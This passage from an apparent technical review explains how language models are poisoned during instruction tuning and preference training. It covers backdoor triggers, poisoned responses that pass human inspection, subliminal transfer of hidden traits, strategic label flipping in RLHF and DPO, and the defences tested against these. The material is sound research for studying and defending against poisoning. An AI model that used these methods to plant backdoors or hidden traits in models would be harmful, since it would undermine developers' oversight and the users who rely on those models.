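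A Nightshade pair is clean in both of the older senses, since the attacker needs no false caption and the caption looks right to a person. But the features the model extracts from the picture don't match the caption. Replacing the caption with a machine-generated one would not necessarily fix this, because if the picture looks like a dog to a person, a captioner that produces the same description a person would will also write "dog".

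In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues trained a network to recognise the pixel changes that Nightshade and similar tools make. It identified nearly all the Nightshade pictures in their tests and could remove much of the alteration, which would let a developer train on the pictures anyway. Checking the captions would not have identified these pictures, because the captions were correct.

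## Is the response a label in instruction tuning?

Instruction tuning is a later stage of training that teaches a pretrained language model to follow requests. Each example consists of a prompt, such as "Summarise this article" followed by the article, and a response that the model should learn to give. Someone can replace the response without touching the prompt, just as they can relabel a picture. Whether the response also works like a label depends on the loss. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁ to yₘ, developers often use

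L = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) ]

Instruction tuning with loss masking uses the next-token loss from pretraining but omits the terms for predicting the prompt. With a 50-token prompt and a 10-token response, the full loss has 59 terms and the masked loss has ten. Masking restores the division between input and target. The prompt serves only as context, so whoever writes the response supplies every target.

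### Who writes each side

The prompt and the response often have different authors. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI collected users' prompts to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model. In such a pipeline, someone else has to answer the prompts. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) treats the response as the label and assumes that a human annotator or another model provides it. A user who submits prompts is then in much the same position as the image-only attacker on a classifier. An attack by such a user is also unlikely to succeed, because InstructGPT trained on only a small fraction of the prompts that people submitted.

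Other developers download complete pairs from public repositories such as Hugging Face, the case that *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies. The publisher of such a dataset writes both the prompt and the response, and so has the powers of a dirty-label attacker. A contractor may have the same powers, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) lists contractors as possible attackers, along with annotators and dataset providers. A third arrangement separates the instruction from the rest of the prompt. Organisations often crowdsource instructions, according to *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), and can attach them to texts that already have labels. A crowdworker might then write the instruction "Is this review positive?" but would not write the review or the answer.

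### One attack with true and false labels

Wan and colleagues ran the same attack with and without label control. They wanted a model to treat any text that mentions "James Bond" as positive. In their clean-label version, every response had to be correct, so that the poison would get past an inspector and still work if the developer relabelled the data. This requirement covers both older meanings of "clean label". In the dirty-label version, the attacker could write any response.

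*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* fine-tuned T5, an older language model, on about 5,000 examples from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, five of which contained poisoned examples. It then tested the model on 13 other classification tasks, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond. With 100 poisoned examples, the model misclassified 92.8% of these texts if the examples had false labels and 55.6% if they had true ones. With true labels, 200 examples raised the rate to only 71.6% and 400 to 77.6%, so an attacker limited to true labels still did worse with four times as many examples.

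Wan and colleagues use a simple model to choose their examples, and it also helps to explain the gap. Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each phrase in a text. Training it on a text labelled "positive" raises the weight of the trigger phrase by an amount proportional to

n(1 − p)

where n is the number of times the phrase occurs and p is the probability of "positive" that the classifier already gives the text. A glowing review might have p = 0.9, so each mention of the phrase counts for 0.1. A hostile review with a false "positive" label might have p = 0.05, so each mention counts for 0.95. False labels let the attacker use examples that the model gets badly wrong. Without them, the attacker has to find true examples that the model happens to misjudge.

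Such examples were scarce. Many of the texts that the search found were mislabeled in the original dataset, and Wan and colleagues removed them by hand. The remaining texts were often only marginally positive. One of their clean-label examples reads, in full, "Hey James Bond!", which another annotator might well call neutral. Even with two possible labels, then, the strongest clean-label poison comes from texts whose correct label is debatable.

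False labels also make the poison easier to find. Wan and colleagues trained a model on the dirty-label data for two epochs (passes over the data) and removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss. This eliminated half of the poison and cut the misclassification rate to 35.2% after retraining, while ordinary accuracy fell by 3.0%. But after six epochs the model had learned the poison too, and removing half of it would have required discarding 53.2% of the data.

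The comparison is limited here because every task in it had a fixed set of labels. Wan and colleagues also attacked translation, summarisation and other free-text tasks, but only with wrong responses, such as the trigger phrase repeated as the whole answer.

### Changing only the instruction

An attacker who can write only the instruction cannot control the response, yet Xu and colleagues found this attacker surprisingly effective. In four classification datasets, they chose examples that already had the label they wanted and rewrote the instructions without changing the texts or labels. After training, the rewritten instruction made the model give that label regardless of the text. The attack poisoned as little as 1% of the data.

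They also made similar changes to the texts instead of the instructions, and comparing the two shows how much the position matters. The table gives the average success rate for FLAN-T5 on the four datasets.

| Change | Made to the text | Made to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 17.3% | 88.1% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 45.9% | 85.8% |
| A fixed, irrelevant sentence | 21.2% (inserted) | 65.6% (replaces the instruction) |

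The best attack on the text reached 46.0%, and the best attack on the instruction reached 95.4%. Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the material that follows. Instruction attacks may also work better because the same rewritten instruction can appear in many poisoned examples, while each rewritten review is different. The result weakens the rule from image classification that correct labels make a backdoor hard to plant. The model could predict the label from the review alone, as an image classifier could from the picture of a bird in CIFAR-10, yet it learns the trigger anyway.

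However, the labels are correct only in a narrow sense. In one variant, the new instruction was a question about the chances of getting a PhD, unrelated to the text or the label. The attack still worked 80.4% of the time. The response "positive" correctly answered the original question about a film review, but it doesn't answer the new one. Because correctness depends on the prompt, an attacker who can rewrite the prompt can make a response wrong without changing it.

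Further tuning on another of the four datasets did not remove the backdoor, and the attack's success rate stayed at 74% or higher. Models already trained on human feedback were harder to poison. On hate-speech detection, for example, the rate was 83.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and 45.6% for the chat version.

### Poisoning a whole task

Sun and colleagues tested what an attacker who writes both the instruction and the response can do to more recent models. The attacker picks a task, such as writing a poem for a given title, and wants the model's answers to mention a particular year, animal, place or person. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so the attacker needs no special trigger. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 other tasks, plus ten poisoned examples of the target task.

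For the poem task, the models produced the attacker's content in 38.8% of answers on average over 16 variants of the attack. With the variant that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Some of this content may not come from the poison, since an unpoisoned model also puts birds in poems. On other tasks, the content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on average, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one point. Vulnerability did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

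Ten examples can be enough partly because no one else contributes examples of the same task. The clean data contained no poems, so the attacker wrote everything the model saw about that task during fine-tuning. An attacker who uses a rare trigger in pretraining has the same advantage, because little other text contains the trigger.

The models also learned more than the exact words in the poison. In one variant, the ten poisoned poems mentioned a total of seven different years. The fine-tuned models used an average of 39 different years from the attacker's list, and 82% of those had not appeared in the poisoned poems.

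Masking the prompt, so that the loss counted only the response, made the attack much more successful. On three of the models, success averaged 38.6% with masking and 17.7% without it. Removing the mask cut success from 37.1% to 4.4% on Qwen-2-7B, but only from 33.5% to 26.3% on Gemma-2-9B. Counting the prompt weakened the attack even though it gave the attacker more targets to write. Sun and colleagues explain that the prompts contain none of the attacker's content, so learning to predict them dilutes the effect of the poisoned responses.

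The headline figures also depend on the training method. They come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights of the same three models, average success was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They attribute the difference to dilution as well, but they used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, which may account for part of it.

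### What counts as a correct response?

A poisoned response can still be a good answer to its prompt, as when a requested poem mentions Guatemala. Sun and colleagues had one model write the poisoned responses and another score how naturally they included the attacker's content. They call the results indistinguishable from ordinary examples, which seems too strong for some variants, where the chosen word appeared in capitals up to five times in one response. Even those responses do what the prompt asks, so a reader's objection would be to their style.

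*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* uses a weaker standard, calling a poisoned example clean-label if the text is grammatical and the response is semantically meaningful. Its attacks make a model insert promotional content into answers or refuse reasonable requests. A fluent but false response would also meet this standard, so a clean-label example may no longer have a correct response.

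Fendley and colleagues propose a measure that they call human label disagreement. In slightly simplified notation, their review prints it as

HLD = Σ m(ℓ(y), x), summed over the poisoned examples

Here ℓ(y) is the attacker's label for the content x, and m is 1 if that label matches the one a person would give and 0 if it doesn't. As printed, the formula counts agreements. A hundred correctly labelled poisons would score 100 and a hundred mislabelled ones would score 0, which is the reverse of what the name suggests. The score is also a total, so it grows with the size of the attack. Both problems are easy to fix by averaging the mismatches over the N poisoned examples:

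HLD = (1/N) Σ (1 − m(ℓ(y), x))

The rate of disagreement with an honest writer can measure label tampering for a classifier with ten labels, but it fails on a prompt such as "Suggest a name for a grey cat". Suppose honest writers pick at random from 100 equally popular names. Two of them agree 1% of the time, so an honest dataset has a disagreement rate of 0.99. An attacker who wants the model to recommend "Pebble" gives that answer to every such prompt. An honest writer would have picked "Pebble" 1% of the time, so the poisoned dataset also has a disagreement rate of 0.99.

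People could instead judge whether each response is acceptable. Both datasets would then score zero, because "Pebble" is an acceptable name for a cat. The datasets differ because honest answers vary and the attacker's do not, but people can't see this when they judge one example at a time.

Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that human labels are hard to collect and that researchers usually limit how noticeable their changes are instead. They add that this is less reliable for text than for images, since inserting "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning. But the cat example would be a problem even with unlimited human labels.

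For free text, we can define A(x) as the set of acceptable responses to a prompt x. A clean-label condition then requires the attacker's response to belong to A(x). The attacker has no choice if A(x) has only one member, as with the label for a picture of a frog, but can pick whichever response suits them if it has thousands. How much label control the attacker keeps under the condition therefore depends on the prompt.

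Sun and colleagues' results fit this account. Average success was 38.8% for poems written from a title alone and 12.3% for stories that had to include a list of facts. Tasks that a language model rated as leaving more freedom were generally easier to poison. However, they compared only four tasks, and even those did not fit the pattern perfectly.

### Harmless responses to the wrong prompts

Tan and colleagues distinguish clean-label poisoning from what they call benign-label poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds a trigger to the input and keeps the original response. In a benign-label attack, the attacker replaces the response with a cooperative one that contains nothing harmful.

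In one set of experiments, the responses were benign and only expressed agreement, but the prompts were unsafe requests that an honest annotator would have refused. A small number of these examples, all containing a trigger, made some open models much more likely to comply with other unsafe requests when the trigger was present. A model with stronger safety training tended to express agreement and then stop. As in pretraining, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

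A filter that reads only the responses would find nothing to remove here. A person who read each prompt with its response would have a better chance of catching the attack, because agreement is the wrong answer to an unsafe request. Tan and colleagues' attacker needs to set the response, unlike an attacker who only submits prompts for others to answer. If "dirty-label" means that the attacker can set labels, this is a dirty-label attack, even though the label looks harmless.

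### Correct responses that carry a hidden trait

Research on subliminal learning suggests that even if an inspector reads both sides of every example and finds each response correct, this may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues (2025), who named the effect, told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers, which contained no reference to owls. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects with code and written-out mathematical reasoning, and later work reports one even with records of which of two answers is better.

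It is hard to say what makes a number sequence correct. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) used paraphrasing, which has a much clearer standard. The teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love a certain animal, had to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects without changing their meaning. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness and discarded all but the best, and a keyword filter removed any that mentioned the animal. The student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining pairs, with the loss computed only on the paraphrases.

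The teacher's preference made this student name dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than a student that had learned from a neutral teacher's paraphrases did. For elephants and wolves the effect was between two and three points, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

In the next test, the content contradicted the preference. A teacher that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences describing them as ugly or vicious, and the filter again kept only faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and in the corresponding test with eagles it rose by 12.8. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same hostile sentences, the preference did not change significantly, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone did not cause the increase.

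Each of these responses does what its prompt asks. The teacher chose among many acceptable paraphrases, and its choices carried information that neither the filters nor the researchers' reading detected. Gisler and colleagues caution that no human checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may have got through. A second judging model rejected about 2% of the paraphrases the first had accepted. The researchers tested only preferences for animals, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect.

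The effect also normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, which limits who can exploit it. Attempts at transfer between different models have had mixed results, and where transfer occurred in ordinary text, the text still contained detectable associations with the trait. An outside attacker would therefore need to generate the data with the model that the developer later fine-tunes. This isn't much of an obstacle if the model is open and anyone can download it.

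### Tracing the trait to its source

If reading the data does not help, a developer could try data attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. One simple version compares the gradient of the example, which is the direction in which training on it would move the weights, with the gradient of the answer "my favourite animal is a dog". If the two gradients point in the same direction, the example gets a high score, regardless of its text.

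*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on number sequences, with three models and three animals for each. The researchers ranked the data by score, then trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth. The difference between the two students shows how well the ranking works. On their scale, 1 means the two differ as much as a fully trained student differs from the original model, and 0 means they do not differ.

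The best method, EK-FAC, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens. It was less reliable when it ranked whole examples, where its score was indistinguishable from zero for three of the nine combinations of model and animal. The two simpler methods helped little. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one case and failed in another.

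A different approach usually did better at the token level. It looks for places where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. These made up about 10% of the data in these experiments. But the approach requires those other teachers, and a developer who downloads a dataset does not have them. The attribution methods have a similar weakness, because the developer must first specify the behaviour to look for. This is easy in an experiment on dogs and elephants, but much harder when an attacker has chosen the trait.

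### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer might also test a suspect dataset by fine-tuning a model on it and watching for strange behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe cases where this test would miss poisoned data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. When they added 100,000 similar lists from the same model without the German instruction, the student answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

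Extra training does not explain this. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced at most 4.0% German answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple model as a possible explanation. In it, the number task adds a to the strength of the German habit, and the name Michael adds b. Poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that a + b = 1, and in this model training puts most of the weight on a. The test questions are ordinary conversation with no number task, so a has no effect and the habit stays hidden. Clean examples contain the task without the name or the habit, which pushes a towards 0 and therefore b towards 1.

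The effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples asked for the name of a bird, and the responses were obsolete names from an 1838 book. The clean examples used names from the same book that are still current. With 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10.0% of answers to Michael sounded like they came from the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, the share rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for another model. Here too, an inspector would have little reason to reject the poison, because an obsolete bird name is at worst an old-fashioned answer.

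Clarke and colleagues saw the strongest effect when the clean data matched the poison in task and format. Unrelated instruction data did not produce it. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, below which dilution did not make it work. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that a developer can judge a dataset separately from the data it will be mixed with.

### Which meaning of "clean label" survives?

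The access meaning carries over to instruction tuning fairly well. A developer can find out who was able to write the responses, and the answer matters in practice. Wan and colleagues require a clean-label attack to survive relabelling. Suppose the developer applies that test by keeping every prompt and having someone trustworthy write new responses. Wan and colleagues' correctly labelled reviews would remain poisonous, as would Xu and colleagues' more sensible instructions. The poems about Guatemala and the agreement with unsafe requests would disappear, because an honest writer would have no reason to produce either. Gisler and colleagues came close to testing this directly when a neutral teacher paraphrased the same sentences and the preference did not appear.

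The appearance meaning of "clean-label" applies only when a prompt has one right answer or very few. For open-ended prompts, researchers have replaced "correct" with "fluent", "harmless" or "faithful", and experiments have produced a working attack or a hidden transfer of traits under each standard. An attacker who has to write acceptable responses still chooses the training targets, and calling the result clean-label obscures that control. Rewriting the responses removes the attacker's control only if the new writer is independent of the attacker. If the developer rewrites them with a model that has the same hidden trait, the new responses may carry it too.

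## What can an attacker do with preference labels alone?

After instruction tuning, developers often train a language model on comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. This preference label is a single bit, and the annotator usually writes neither the prompt nor the answers. An attacker can therefore once again control the labels without controlling the data, as was possible when annotators sorted photographs of frogs and airplanes. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, argue that the most realistic attacker at this stage is a dishonest annotator, who can set labels but cannot change any text.

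### How training uses one bit

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y). If an annotator compares the answers y⁺ and y⁻, the probability that they prefer y⁺ is

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, and a reward gap of 2 gives 0.88.

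In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a network that assigns scores to answers. If the annotator preferred y⁺, the loss for that comparison is

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the instruction-tuned model this stage started from.

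Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It relies on a formula for the best policy under that penalty, where a policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to possible answers:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives β log[ π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

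L = −log σ(m), where m = β( log[ π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − log[ π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

The margin m is positive if the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference model does. Flipping the label swaps the two answers, which turns m into −m. If m is 2, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13. The rise always equals m, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m.

### What one flip does

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, work out the effect of a flip for a simple kind of model called a log-linear policy. A fixed encoder turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers φ(x, y), called features, and training adjusts one weight per feature. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where θ is the list of weights. If ψ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻) is the difference between the two answers' features, then

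m = β(θ·ψ − c)

where c depends only on the reference model. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which is

- −βσ(−m)ψ with the original label
- +βσ(m)ψ with the flipped label

Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly βψ. The original label pushes the model towards y⁺, and the flipped label pushes it away. As the model comes to favour y⁺, the first push weakens and the second strengthens, but their sizes always add up to the same amount. An attacker who knows the features can therefore calculate each flip's contribution before training begins.

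An invented example with one feature, politeness, shows how an attacker could use this. In each of ten comparisons, the preferred answer is one unit more polite, so ψ = 1. Suppose β = 1, the reference model is indifferent to politeness (θ = 0), and the total loss includes a penalty of θ²/2 to keep the weight θ finite. The gradient of the total loss is −10σ(−θ) + θ, so honest training ends at θ = 1.63, where the gradient is zero.

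Suppose an attacker wants θ = −1, which makes the model favour rude answers. With honest labels, the gradient at that point is −10σ(1) − 1 = −8.31, and each flipped label adds 1. Eight flips almost cancel the gradient, and training then ends at θ = −0.90. A target of −2 would take 10.8 flips, but there are only ten comparisons. Flipping all ten labels gives θ = −1.63, which is the negative of the result with honest labels and the lowest value any set of labels can produce.

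Suppose a second feature records whether an answer recommends a certain brand. If no answer in the dataset does, or if both answers in every pair do, ψ is zero for that feature in every comparison, and no flip can change its weight. A label-only attacker can therefore only strengthen, weaken or reverse preferences about features on which paired answers already differ.

In an ordinary neural network, flipping a label still changes the gradient by a definite amount, but that amount depends on the current weights. The attacker's sum is therefore valid at only one point in training, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees extend to such models.

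### Which labels the attacker flips

With many features, the attacker looks for a set of comparisons to flip whose gradient changes βψ add up to the opposite of the honest gradient at the target. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of flips. If the features are scaled so that each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, a single flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips to cancel an honest gradient of length G at the target.

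The researchers tested two approximate search methods on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. Both methods found the same seven flips, and training on the altered labels produced a policy about 19 times as far from the honest policy as from the target. But the researchers had built the target by picking seven comparisons at random and working out what flipping them would do. The test therefore shows that the methods can recover a known set of flips, but not how many flips an attacker would need for a goal chosen in advance.

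A larger experiment better shows how much an attacker gains by choosing which labels to flip. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from the same source in three ways. They measured how far each trained policy was from the honest policy on lists of 100 candidate answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

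Random flips gave a divergence of 0.041. Flipping the comparisons with the largest feature differences gave 0.155. A targeted attack, which aimed to move the model as far from the reference as honest training would, but in the opposite direction, gave 0.289. Choosing which labels to flip therefore let an attacker do about seven times as much damage, by this measure, with the same number of flips (48,000).

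A 30% budget is very large, and the researchers describe it as a stress test. They also ran the targeted attack with smaller budgets on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. Flipping 5% of the labels left 67–70% of the gradient at the target uncancelled, while flipping 30% left 10–17%. In this model, an attacker must flip a substantial share of the labels to reverse everything the comparisons teach.

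### Longer answers from 5% of the labels

An attacker with a narrower goal needs less. *RankPoison* (2024), which Kusaka and colleagues call RLHFPoison, flips labels to make a model write longer answers while changing its other behaviour as little as possible. This goal suits a label-only attacker because the two answers in a comparison usually differ in length already.

Kusaka and colleagues repeated the attack with 5% of the labels flipped and then looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. For a reward model with fixed features, the labels affect the result only through a sum of feature differences. If three comparisons have differences of 1, 1 and 2 in a single feature, flipping the first two labels has the same effect as flipping the third, so the attacker needs one flip instead of two. Such substitutes are easier to find when the dataset has many more comparisons than the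 model has features.

The experiments used three language models, trained with DPO on two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) and HH-RLHF (160,800). The table shows how much longer their answers were, on average, than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Increase with 5% flipped | Flips saved | Increase with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13.4% | 40% |
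| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 10.6% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 8.2% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30.4% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 29.8% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 20.0% | 127% |

On HH-RLHF, flipping about 8,000 labels more than doubled the length of the two larger models' answers. The attacker could also save more flips on this dataset, but the attack became weaker. For Phi-3.5-mini, using 30% fewer flips halved the effect. The theory does not fully cover these runs, because the researchers trained the whole models, which changed the features. They found no saving in flips on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

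Kusaka and colleagues conclude that a reward model with more features is harder to steer by flipping labels. Their proof applies to a fixed encoder. If training can also change the encoder, the attacker does much better in their worst case, although they consider that case unlikely in practice.

### What writing the text adds

An attacker who can also write prompts or answers can add text that the existing comparisons lack. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack that controlled both the trigger and the label, and planted a backdoor with about 5% of the preference data. A label-only attacker could not insert a new trigger into the prompts. They could at most use a phrase that some prompts already contain, and they would need comparisons in which one of the answers already shows the unwanted behaviour.

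Kusaka and colleagues put *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) in the same group because its attacker injects poisoned comparisons into the dataset. *PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests more broadly how vulnerable language models are to poisoned preference data. In *RankPoison*, a 5% budget is the share of existing labels that the attacker reverses, while for Rando and Tramèr it is a share of data in which the attacker also controls the trigger, so the equal percentages don't show that the two attackers are equally powerful.

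An attacker sometimes does better by flipping existing labels than by writing new comparisons. According to Yang and colleagues, Nika and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker who can only add comparisons needs a number that grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. In the politeness example, an attacker needs about 31 reversed copies of the ten comparisons to reach θ = −1, because each copy adds only σ(−1) = 0.27 to the gradient. With 100 honest comparisons, the attacker needs about 276 copies. Flipping labels instead takes about 8 flips with ten comparisons and 74 with 100. A flip has more effect than a copy because it also removes an honest comparison that was pushing θ the other way.

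The number of flips needed still grows in proportion to the dataset, since the honest gradient at the target is a sum over the whole dataset. The pretraining backdoor avoided this growth, needing only about 250 documents, because its trigger appeared nowhere else, whereas the attacker in the politeness example contradicts every other comparison. If an attacker writes comparisons with a new trigger, the honest data has no gradient for the trigger's feature. In the log-linear model, the number needed would then depend on the penalty for leaving the reference model and not on the honest comparisons.

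It is less clear why Rando and Tramèr, who did have a trigger, needed as much as 5%. One possible reason is that in RLHF the poison acts on the reward model, which the language model learns from in a separate stage. Yang and colleagues note that reward errors may affect the final policy in ways that depend on the details of that stage. A single percentage also cannot show whether the attack would need more comparisons in a larger dataset.

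Some preference labels come from the public. Hilel and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning through users' upvotes and downvotes, where the attacker is an ordinary user. This attacker cannot edit the model's answers or flip other people's labels. But they write the prompt, which strongly influences the answer they vote on, so they have some control over content, unlike an annotator who works through a fixed list of comparisons. A developer that accepted votes only on prompts it chose would remove that control and leave the user with only the label.

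### When neither label is wrong

An attacker can bias a dataset by flipping only labels that an honest annotator could have given either way. In the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with equal rewards each win half of the time, so either label is plausible. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 such ties, and honest annotators pick the longer answer in about 500 of them. A dishonest annotator who always picks the longer answer changes about 500 labels. The bias is visible only to someone who compares answer lengths across the whole dataset.

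The slant could also be one that nobody would think to look for. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), which extends the work on hidden traits in number sequences, tests whether a judge can pass on a preference for cats, lions or pandas to a student model by scoring sequences of numbers. The judge and the student are both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge writes none of the text that the student learns from, so it could pass on a trait only through its preferences. In one variant, the researchers replaced each original prompt with "Produce numbers" so that the judge would attend to the sequence itself. They tested for the trait with multiple-choice questions that also offered a phoenix and a penguin, to separate a real preference from a guess.

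An attacker may not even need to set labels. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) developed a method called logit-linear selection, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes and tests. It starts with an instruction s that describes a trait, such as flattering the user, and scores each comparison by how much that instruction strengthens a teacher model's preference for the winning answer. In simplified form, the score is

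score = log[ p(y⁺ | x, s)/p(y⁻ | x, s) ] − log[ p(y⁺ | x)/p(y⁻ | x) ]

If the teacher assigns the winning answer twice the probability of the losing one without the instruction and three times the probability with it, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method uses this score to select comparisons for a training set. The selected comparisons look unrelated to the trait, but DPO training on them produces the trait, even in models other than the teacher. More attackers can therefore use this method than can use subliminal learning from number sequences.

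*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* selected subsets of Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, that made every student model tested more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the target, than it was before training or after training on a random subset. The answers and labels in these subsets were unchanged, so an attacker who can choose which comparisons to keep can pass a check of every label and every text. SALVE, the paper's detection method, did pick up the traits in the selected data, so such poisoning is detectable in principle.

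### Training that tolerates flipped labels

If reviewers cannot find the flipped labels, developers can try to limit the damage. One approach corrects for random mistakes. If annotators flip each label independently with a known probability ε, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) replace the loss for a comparison with

L = [ (1 − ε)·ℓ(m) − ε·ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε), where ℓ(m) = −log σ(m)

At ε = 0.3, the loss for each comparison is 1.75 times the loss with the given label minus 0.75 times the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss with the true labels.

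Yang and colleagues designed their robust version of DPO for an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. Flipping a label changes the gradient by βψ. The length of that change is the same whichever answer the annotator preferred, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. If the developer expects at most K flips, the method removes the K comparisons whose flips would change the gradient most, whether or not they were flipped, and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives less weight to those with larger possible changes.

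For N comparisons, they prove that no attack with at most K flips can move the average gradient further from the honest one than

B + Kδ/(N − K)

Here δ is the largest effect among the remaining comparisons, and B is the change that removing comparisons would cause even if all the labels were honest. Under further assumptions about the training process, this also limits how far the final policy can be from the honest one.

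Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, K is 100, and the effects are 2 for 100 of the comparisons and 0.5 for the others. Without a defence, an attacker can move the average gradient by at most 100 × 2/1,000 = 0.2. After trimming, the attacker's part of the limit falls to 100 × 0.5/900, or about 0.06. But Yang and colleagues' general formula for B allows it to be as large as 0.25, which brings the total to about 0.31. The formula always includes the full undefended worst case, so this version of the guarantee cannot be used to show that trimming helps. The true B can be much smaller, but experiments are needed to find out whether it is small enough for trimming to help.

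The table shows how the defences perform on the 160,000 comparisons described above. Each figure is the KL divergence from honest training, so lower is better. The penalty keeps the weights close to those of the reference model.

| Labels flipped | No defence | Random-noise correction | Trimming | Penalty alone | Trimming with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
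| 30%, at random | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 30%, largest effects | 0.155 | 0.304 | 0.018 | 0.109 | 0.080 |
| 30%, targeted | 0.289 | 1.079 | 0.335 | 0.130 | 0.118 |

The noise correction worked best against random flips but increased the damage from both attacks in which the attacker chose which comparisons to flip. Learning theorists had found a similar difference between random label noise and errors chosen by an adversary. Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than no defence because it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons and also discarded many honest ones.

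Adding the penalty reduced the targeted attack to 0.118, but the penalty alone achieved most of that reduction. Two older methods, designed for changes in the kind of data rather than attacks, did slightly better, at 0.103 and 0.107. The penalty also has a downside when nobody attacks. In the smaller tests with 5% of the labels flipped, every method that used it ended up further from honest training than undefended DPO did.

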